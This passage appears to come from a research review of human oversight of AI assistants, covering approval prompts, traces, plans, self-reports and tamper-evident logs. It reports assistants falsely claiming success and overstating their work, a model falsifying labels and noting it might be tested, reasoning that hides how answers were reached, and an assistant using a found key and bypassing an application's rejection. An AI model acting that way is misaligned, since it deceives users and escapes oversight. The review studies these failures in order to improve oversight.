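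People notice some failures that they later recall only when reminded. Before seeing any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an assistant let them down, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that fitted the definition. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, every category was familiar from experience to at least one of them. Excessive flattery was familiar to 81% of those who rated it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that waits for users to report problems will therefore hear about only some of the failures its users notice.

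The survey also asked what people would do differently after a failure. People who had experienced the failure most often proposed giving the assistant better instructions, which made up 36% of their long-term changes. They tended to restrict the assistant's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand after it misrepresented something. One participant had made a habit of reading the list of changed lines before accepting any code, instead of trusting the assistant's summary. This habit helps with later failures of the same kind, but the participant formed it only after happening to catch one.

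### Supervising an assistant on manipulative web pages

People can also oversee an assistant by watching it act instead of checking its finished work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites resembling popular shops, video services and social networks, and put one manipulative design, or "dark pattern", in each. One site had a pre-ticked box to share the user's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart.

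Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's assistant Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work, shown beside its written plan. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play on, or disagree by skipping the rest. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

Traps were avoided more often in supervised work than by people working alone. The avoidance rate was higher in ten tasks, equal in four and lower in two, and the average across tasks was 85%, compared with 72% for people working alone. Supervision raised the rate from 33% to 80% in the task with the ticked box, but only from 20% to 33% in the task with information disguised as irrelevant. Each task's rates are based on about 11 people per group, so the two declines could easily be chance.

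Despite this improvement, supervisors more often reported seeing nothing manipulative (66% of tasks) than when they worked alone (59%). They often avoided a trap without identifying it, because they stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

Operator probably accounts for much of the rest. When Tang and colleagues ran it on the same 16 sites with no supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 and stopped to ask the user on the other five. People supervising Operator avoided the manipulation more than 90% of the time on each of those 11 sites. On the other five, their avoidance rate ranged from 25% to 82% and averaged 54%. That is still better than the 33% that people managed alone on those five sites, but it is a much less impressive result for human oversight than the overall figure.

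In interviews, participants explained why they had noticed so little. Several had looked only at the product on the page that Operator selected, a narrowing of attention that the researchers call attentional tunnelling. One accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and realised that they might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the assistant was doing what it did, and the effort of following it left them less able to judge the page.

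The study's participants had nothing at stake, since the personal details were fictional and the purchases weren't real. Operator is also a 2025 system, and newer assistants may be vulnerable to different tricks. The tunnelling is likely to persist across models, because it comes from watching an assistant make the choices.

### Everyday messages and unplanned errors

Most users of assistants will not be programmers, and there is less evidence about them. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave 300 American adults an everyday writing task, such as answering a message from their mother about work. Participants wrote their own reply, then compared it with an assistant's draft that gave away private information, such as a confidential project. The survey didn't mention privacy until they had chosen between the two.

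Nearly half (48%) preferred the assistant's draft or thought both were good. The researchers then pointed out the private details and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one. The participants' own drafts had disclosed 15.7% of the items they rated harmful. Sending the versions they preferred would have raised this to 38.4%, or to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent the assistant's. Only 28% of participants chose their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. The others mostly judged the writing, for example by whether it sounded personal or catchy.

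The researchers deliberately chose drafts that leaked private information, and the models that wrote them are now several generations old. A current assistant might leak much less often. However, the study measured how people respond to a leak in front of them, and there is no obvious reason why better models would make readers more alert. Its standard for a departure was also unusually good, because each participant decided what counted as harmful instead of relying on the researchers' view of privacy.

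People without a software background also let departures through in a more recent simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who wrote their own rules for what the assistant could do, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of which the participants had personally approved.

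Errors that nobody planted are harder to study, because there is no complete list of them to check against. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records three real experiments run by one person and a team of AI assistants. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the assistants that did the detailed work. Other assistants often found an error first, so these percentages don't mean that the person missed the rest through inattention. The count also leaves out any error that nobody found.

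The assistants tended to find problems in code and logs, whereas the person was useful for judging whether the results made physical sense. This may explain why the person reading the output was the best detector in the eight weeks of failures that *When Errors Become Narratives* describes. Someone who knows what the result should look like can recognise a wrong one without knowing how it was produced. The programming study is consistent with this, since the participants who caught the refund error had to know what the total should be.

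### How far the evidence reaches

Across the experiments, people who were actively checking an assistant's work still missed a large share of silent departures, and usually felt no doubt when they did. The results don't establish how large that share is in ordinary use, and the artificial conditions push the estimate in both directions. In the programming study, a third of tasks contained a silent defect, the brief spelled out every requirement and the participants knew researchers were recording them, all of which should have made errors easier to catch than in daily life. But the code was unfamiliar and nothing depended on it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been more serious.

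Users also know their own affairs better than they know a stranger's code. A person waiting for a letter from the mortgage lender may notice within a day that it hasn't arrived, without checking anything. None of these studies could capture this kind of detection, because each lasted only one session. The manipulative-website study and the privacy study involved everyday tasks, but they asked people to judge a recording or a single draft on behalf of an imaginary user.

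A field study could settle this question. Several hundred ordinary users would let an assistant handle their real email, bookings and shopping for a few months, after agreeing that some of its actions would be deliberate departures. The researchers would keep these rare and easy to reverse, such as archiving a message that the user had asked to keep. If one task in 50 contained a departure, 300 users with 50 tasks each would encounter 300 departures, about four times as many as in the programming study and at a far more realistic rate. The researchers would also log every action so that independent reviewers could look for departures that nobody had planted.

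Users would report problems whenever they noticed them, and these reports would be used to calculate the hit rate, the detection delay and the rate of false alarms. At the end, each user would see the departures they had missed and say which ones they minded. If some users had a human delegate do the same work, with the same departures, the study would also show how much of the difficulty is specific to the assistant rather than common to all delegation.

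## Do plans, approval prompts and activity traces help people notice?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged an assistant's finished work. Products also let users see what the assistant plans to do and watch it work, and developers present these displays as the way to stay in control. When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the assistant would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh quote this announcement as an example of treating the user as the safety mechanism. Whether users can fill that role depends on what they notice in each display.

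### What the user sees, and when

A user who types "clear my inbox and book the trip" may first see a plan, such as "archive newsletters, delete promotions, find the cheapest flight, book it". In plan review, the user can edit or reject the plan before the assistant acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a further checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. This checkpoint is an approval prompt, such as "Permanently delete 212 messages?" with buttons to allow or deny.

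While the assistant works, a live view shows its actions in the browser, and the user can pause the assistant or take over. The trace lists each action, often with a screenshot and the model's explanation, and remains available afterwards. Some designs add a summary of the requirements the result had to meet and the assumptions the assistant made, such as "treated mail from banks as advertising".

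Suppose the assistant mistakes a letter from the user's mortgage lender for a promotion and is about to delete it. The plan looks fine because "delete promotions" doesn't show what the assistant counts as a promotion. The approval prompt covers the letter, but the user would have to open the list of 212 messages to find it. The trace contains the letter's subject line among hundreds of others. The list of assumptions shows the mistaken rule, provided that whatever writes the list identifies the rule as an assumption.

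*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the assistant does something irreversible before it asks for approval, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

### Plans prevent more than they reveal

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an assistant on live websites. The study compared four strategies, which differed in how the user and the assistant divided the work and how closely the user was involved. The assistant took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions to the same degree once they were visible. Interviews and comments indicated that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision.

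This makes sense if planning works mainly by getting users to state expectations they would otherwise leave unstated. A user who sees "delete promotions" in a plan and adds "but keep anything from a bank" has removed one cause of departures, but is no better at noticing the departures that remain.

People do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine a request. A first plan often isn't quite what the user wants, and it is easy to change because nothing has happened yet. We therefore can't tell from the 39% how many bad plans users catch.

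A plan can even make later checking worse. Dhanorkar and co-authors interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, 12 from the large technology company where the researchers also worked. During planning, the developers questioned the assistant's design choices, split large jobs into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. But when the work was finished, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the assistant had done, and judged the code partly by how good the plan had looked.

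A plan can't show whether the assistant followed it, because the assistant writes it before the work begins. If the assistant later skips a step, or loses a condition when its context window fills up, the plan won't show that. To find out, users have to compare the plan with something else.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and cites this as evidence of approval fatigue. But it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly every action is proper, an attentive user would also approve nearly every prompt, so the high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue.

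A little arithmetic shows how little the approval rate reveals. Let *b* be the base rate of departures among the prompts, *h* the user's hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of prompts that the user rejects is then

*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Two users can both approve 97% of prompts even if one has a hit rate of 100% and the other has a hit rate of zero. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are for departures. The first user rejects all 10, along with 20 proper actions, while the second approves all 10 and rejects 30 proper actions.

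The approval rate also leaves out actions for which no prompt appeared. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures are good evidence that users find the prompts tiresome, but researchers can't tell what people miss without knowing which prompts were dangerous.

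### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its monitor on the same commands.

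The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, which Anthropic also gives.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the monitor could each have blocked commands, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the monitor alone. The other 110 would have got past both.

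Testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of that command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had reached their 50th prompt may have been faster and less careful from the start.

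The size of the gap deserves some caution. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either side. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Still, the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and people approved six out of every seven. Even if people were several times more careful with their own work, they would miss many.

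The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose their mode, so those who approved manually may have had different habits or riskier projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

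### Prompts in plain language

People outside software did much better in Yan's simulated day, in which seven of the assistant's 18 actions overstepped. One group of 34 participants, who had to approve or deny every action, blocked about 60% of the actions that overstepped and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

The group's 60% hit rate may understate how well participants did, because 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Without that action, the hit rate rises to 68%. Participants were strictest about a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only seven allowed, but 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

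Several differences could explain why these participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money, whereas readers have to work out what a shell command does. There were only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions overstepped, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Because these differences occurred together, we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

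Cutting the number of prompts didn't help by itself. In a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. These participants saw far fewer routine prompts, but they blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group asked about every action.

A third group, of 35 people, wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked only 40% of the actions that overstepped. When a prompt for one of these actions appeared, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the danger was already under control. Participants in all three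 groups said they felt highly in control. Yan recruited some of this group later than the other groups, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

Fatigue therefore can't be the whole problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to argue that an interruption helps only if it makes the person think rather than click out of habit. A prompt can also come at a poor moment. *When Should Users Check?* treats timing as a scheduling problem. Checking every step wastes time, but a mistake found at the end may force the user to redo everything that followed it. The paper's model places checks where they save the most time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred its intermediate checks to a single check at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more silent departures when they get earlier checks.

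### Watching the assistant work

A live view can help only if somebody is watching it. In the first of three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants said they wanted to leave it running while they did something else. In the aquarium task, only two noticed that Magentic-UI had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. It had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

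The developers whom Dhanorkar and co-authors interviewed also rarely watched the assistant work. Most didn't look at its reasoning unless something seemed wrong, and those who did only skimmed it. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. Delegating work in small pieces made this more reasonable, since each piece finished quickly and they could review the result. Watching also had limited benefit because correcting a mistake partway through a task often failed. One developer found it easier to stop the assistant, rewrite the instruction and start again.

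Watching an assistant closely can narrow people's attention too much, as the attentional tunnelling among Operator's supervisors showed. A live view draws attention to what the assistant is doing, but the departure may be in something the assistant ignored.

Passi and Singh found a more promising approach in the biology laboratory they studied for Data & Society, a research institute. In one task, the assistant had to work out from video when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging forward. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over time instead of following the assistant's steps. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he would know at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

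The plot works because it shows something Ryo already knows how to judge. A comparable display for email might list only the deleted messages from people or companies the user has written to before. That list would be short and would probably include the message from the mortgage lender.

Some errors don't show up even in a good plot. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If the assistant moves data from one kind to the other without adjusting the numbering, every label ends up one video frame away from the movement it describes. The program runs without an error and the lines still alternate, so the plot looks right.

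### Reading the trace

Users who don't watch an assistant work can read a complete trace later, but its length makes this difficult. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating assistants, had to find which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The five exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about as many as a research paper.

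Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 newcomers use two commercial assistants, Operator and Manus, for simple tasks of the kind these products advertise. Participants usually completed the tasks and were impressed, but the researchers identified five main barriers to using the assistants. One was that the assistants communicated too much. Another was that they acted as though users already trusted them, without first establishing that they deserved it.

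Some departures, though, are visible only in the record of how the assistant worked. In another task at the biology laboratory, the assistant had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed the check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the assistant had reached its answer. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

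Those researchers were examining the assistant's methods as part of their job, but ordinary users of a trace did poorly in the first Magentic-UI study. The 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm and familiar with assistants, could follow the trace, open screenshots and take over the browser. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna appetisers and ten of 12 calculations of savings from aquarium passes.

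In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In the most common aquarium mistake, Magentic-UI couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. This happened in six attempts. The participant didn't notice in three of them, and in the other three noticed but still didn't reach the right answer.

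### Shorter summaries

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense the trace. A flowchart showed the assistant's main actions as connected boxes, a citation design gave a short written justification with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements and assumptions, also with links. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three completed tasks, two of which had wrong answers. The full trace remained available.

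| Design | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took the longest. The flowchart, which emphasised the process most, had the lowest hit rate. This fits people's tendency to trust an answer when the process looks sensible, even though the assistant may have carried out one of the steps badly.

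The evidence for this ranking is thin. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design also had different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may just have been easier to spot. Participants' opinions were a poor guide. On average, they liked the original trace least, yet the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

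In the third study, a fairer test, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with a new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two sets. The new interface kept the trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence.

The researchers compared the interfaces using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6, *g*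 = 0.85).

The gain in accuracy amounts to only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that both extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had doubted when they used the old trace. The new design therefore slightly reduced false alarms but did not help people catch more wrong answers. Dissanayake and colleagues would call this a rise in perceived oversight, people's own sense of how well they checked, without a rise in effective oversight.

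With only 12 participants, the estimates of these effects are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for time saved includes zero, while the intervals are −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and 0.01 to 1.88 for misplaced confidence. The study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Many participants also redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

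The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements, which repeated any mistake in the trace, encouraged false confidence. They wrote the requirements and highlighted the evidence by hand. A product would need software to do this, which could introduce further mistakes.

### Matching the display to the departure

On this evidence, a plan is the best place for users to settle what they want, particularly when a request leaves a lot open. An approval prompt is worth the interruption when an action can't be undone and its consequences fit in a sentence, as with a payment or a public post. It works poorly for a bulk deletion, because the total number of messages doesn't show the user the one that matters. A list of assumptions should help most when the assistant has guessed something about the user, and it can save time for someone who was going to check anyway. The full trace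 is mainly useful to people who already suspect a problem or need to approve the method as well as the result.

None of these displays has yet been shown to make ordinary users much better at catching silent departures. The evidence is most uncertain for approval prompts, where hit rates range from 14% among Anthropic's testers to about 60% among Yan's participants. An experiment could explain much of that gap by randomly assigning people to see the same risky actions described either as technical commands or in plain language, after either ten or a hundred routine prompts. It would also vary how many of the actions were risky. If plain language kept the hit rate high after a hundred prompts, even when risky actions were rare, designers could fix the problem with better wording. If the hit rate still fell sharply, they would have to reserve prompts for very few actions.

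Research on summaries needs a larger version of the third Magentic-UI study, with a few hundred people checking tasks from their own lives. Some participants would see the list of assumptions without green ticks, to test whether the ticks cause the false confidence. Others would see a list written by software, with its mistakes left in. Researchers would need to report correctly detected errors and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can rise even when people catch no more errors.

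## Can the assistant's own report and its logs be relied on?

The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study repeated whatever mistakes the trace contained, and any display built on a poor record has the same weakness. For better evidence, users need records that the model has less influence over, such as the harness's log and those kept by shops, banks and mail services.

### How often "done" is wrong

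Researchers test a self-report by comparing the assistant's closing message with the real state of the system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, where the contents of a database show whether the assistant did the job. Among assistants designed to signal explicitly that they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. Across models, this rate ranged from 13% to 89% within each of the study's two benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that 64 of 71 failures ended with a claim of success.

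These percentages describe failed tasks, but a user who reads "done" doesn't know whether the task failed. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the assistant completes and *c* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every real success, the share of its success messages that are false is

(1 − *s*)*c* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

With *c* at 75.8%, 43% of success messages are false if the assistant completes half its tasks, and 8% if it completes nine in ten. A more capable assistant's success messages are therefore more reliable, even if it doesn't admit a larger share of its failures. But the false messages then come after long runs of true ones, when people seem to check least.

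In AppWorld, assistants often looked through an app's data, changed nothing and said they had finished. They did this more often on easy tasks, after very little exploration. A user could catch many of these failures by opening the app.

Coding reports can be harder to check because much of what they contain is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims by type and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the assistant merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". Each step had succeeded, but the work had gone to the wrong place because the pull request, the formal proposal to change the code, drew on a different branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. In 56 claims, the assistant treated a partial result as proof of the final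 one. For example, it told a user that a program "should start normally" after a test that hadn't touched the program's actual services.

Users run into this outside benchmarks too. Of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 10.3% involved an assistant misreporting its own actions, and 3.2% involved a false account of the files or systems it was working on. One user later found that the assistant had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. That is a share of the problems found, so it doesn't measure how many sessions contained a false report.

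Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, use the term "agentic upward deception" for an assistant that conceals its failure and does things nobody requested without reporting them. The term compares the assistant to an employee hiding bad news from a manager, which suggests a motive. But assistants can give false reports even when users don't press them for good news, as they did in the tests in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, which put no pressure on them to lie or hide anything.

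### What the 2026 system cards add

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple honesty test in which the model receives a task that needs web search, but the search tool is unavailable. In the updated version of the test, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra failed to acknowledge in its final message that search was unavailable in 1.6% of runs, compared with 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra had a time budget of between four simulated minutes and a simulated year, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

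In coding tasks, Sol's rate of misleading final reports was four times Astra's. These reports included false claims about completed actions, checks and ongoing background work. The improvement also depends on which model a product uses. With the broken search tool, the failure rate of GPT-6 Luna, another model in the family, was still about a third of its predecessor's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions its products include to prevent it, so the results don't estimate how often users see a false report.

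A replay of real work comes closer to that. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had each model continue them in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's attempts for low-severity problems, compared with 19.46% of Sol's. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as examples of such problems, but the percentages include other kinds too.

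The fall from 19.46% to 13.62% may partly reflect cases the monitor missed. It judged each attempt from the model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, disputes several of OpenAI's conclusions, including the assumption that the apparent improvement in Astra's behaviour is good news. The broken-search result is less open to this objection, because that test depends on the contents of the final message.

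Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so a user who asks "are you sure?" does not get an independent check. Apollo warned against reading much into Astra's low rate, because in 50.6% of its samples at maximum reasoning effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test.

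Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic has also broadened its alignment testing to cover impossible tasks, where the only honest report is that the assistant couldn't do the job. But users can't learn from an overall score how often the assistant falsely claims to have finished a task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards score "false completion claims" separately.

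The cards for the earlier Claude Opus 5 describe two weaknesses that would make its reports less reliable. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, other assistants that it gives parts of a job, without verifying them. Its final message to the user may then unintentionally repeat a subagent's false report.

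Outside checks on these matters are still limited. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how much Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research before the model was released. Its summary does not include an assessment of the model's alignment.

### Training a model to report its own violations

If an assistant's closing message tends to overstate the quality of its work, a developer could ask for a separate report and reward only its honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult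 judgments.

During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so reporting a shortcut doesn't lower that reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it marked the requirement as failed.

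On tests designed to provoke violations, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of all runs, and 44% if it broke them in one run in ten. To use confessions as a detector, a company would also need to know how often the model confesses to something it didn't do.

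The model that scores the confessions also doesn't need to know what really happened. It rewards a structured account backed by evidence, which assumes that a true account is easier to write than a consistent false one. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge that the model being trained could fool. That model learned to trick the judge of its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn a good score for the confession.

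Nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it means that self-reports can miss a large class of departures, the mistakes an assistant doesn't notice. An assistant that mistakes the mortgage lender's letter for an advertisement wouldn't know it had an error to report. The list of uncertainties might still help if the assistant recorded any doubt about mail from banks.

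OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model with relatively little computation and data. OpenAI also tested confessions about the model's last answer, and those tests don't show whether a model could account as accurately for several hundred actions in someone's inbox, particularly after compaction had removed the original instructions from its context window.

### What a summary of the reasoning establishes

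Many products show users a summary of the model's reasoning as it works, such as "Checking which emails are promotions". The summary is based on the chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts or answers. The chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the action, and the summary may leave out part of the chain of thought.

An incriminating line in the assistant's reasoning is valuable evidence. Zhou and colleagues knew from such lines that assistants had noticed the conflict behind a harmful booking. A summary with nothing alarming in it is much weaker evidence, because a user would see the same summary whether the assistant had behaved well, misunderstood the task or not written down its reasons.

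The chain of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI measured how well models can control what they write in it by giving them rules to follow while reasoning. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rule in 16.1% of cases and Astra in 60.9%. When asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A user who read even a perfect summary of that passage would have learned nothing about how Astra got the answer. Astra can also do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

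These are laboratory results, and in this test the researchers had told the model how to write its reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In everyday use, a summary may well show an ordinary misreading, such as "treating the lender's message as a promotion", and a user who notices it can step in, but a summary with no visible mistake doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

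Users often don't need the assistant's reasoning. Someone looking for a missing letter, for example, mainly wants to know what happened to it, and a good log can show that. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions from a record of the actions alone.

### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the assistant permanently deletes the lender's letter. A useful entry would contain at least the following.

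| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 on 3 March | Shows whether the action came before or after an instruction to stop |
| Action | Permanently delete a message | Distinguishes deletion from archiving |
| Arguments | Message number, sender and subject | Identifies the item affected |
| Result | The mail service confirmed the deletion | Separates an attempt from a completed action |
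| Authority | The request "clear my inbox", with no approval prompt | Shows what the assistant relied on as permission |

Logs are most likely to omit the last field, because ordinary software needs only a valid password or key. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, as if it were that service. Slack's record might then show only that the service had read messages. A reviewer would need the harness's log to learn that the assistant had used the key, and the user's instructions to learn that nobody had given permission.

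In another simulated task, Astra was setting up fake users for testing when the application rejected its request. Astra then created the memberships directly in the database. A log attached to the application would contain the rejected request but could miss the change to the database. Engineers therefore need to log activity at each place where an assistant can cause a change, and keep the logs where the assistant can't edit or disable them. OpenAI's examples of serious misbehaviour include switching off monitoring systems.

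### A hash chain with three entries

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone could have altered it. The company that runs the assistant often holds the log, and in a dispute it may prefer a different version of events. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the text, but in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each fingerprint in the chain covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

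*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*).

Suppose the log has three entries:

1. Moved 212 messages to the trash.
2. Permanently deleted a letter from the mortgage lender.
3. Booked a flight.

Starting from an agreed value *h*(0), the harness computes

*h*(1) = *H*(*h*(0), entry 1)

*h*(2) = *H*(*h*(1), entry 2)

*h*(3) = *H*(*h*(2), entry 3).

It then sends *h*(3) to the user or to an independent service for safekeeping.

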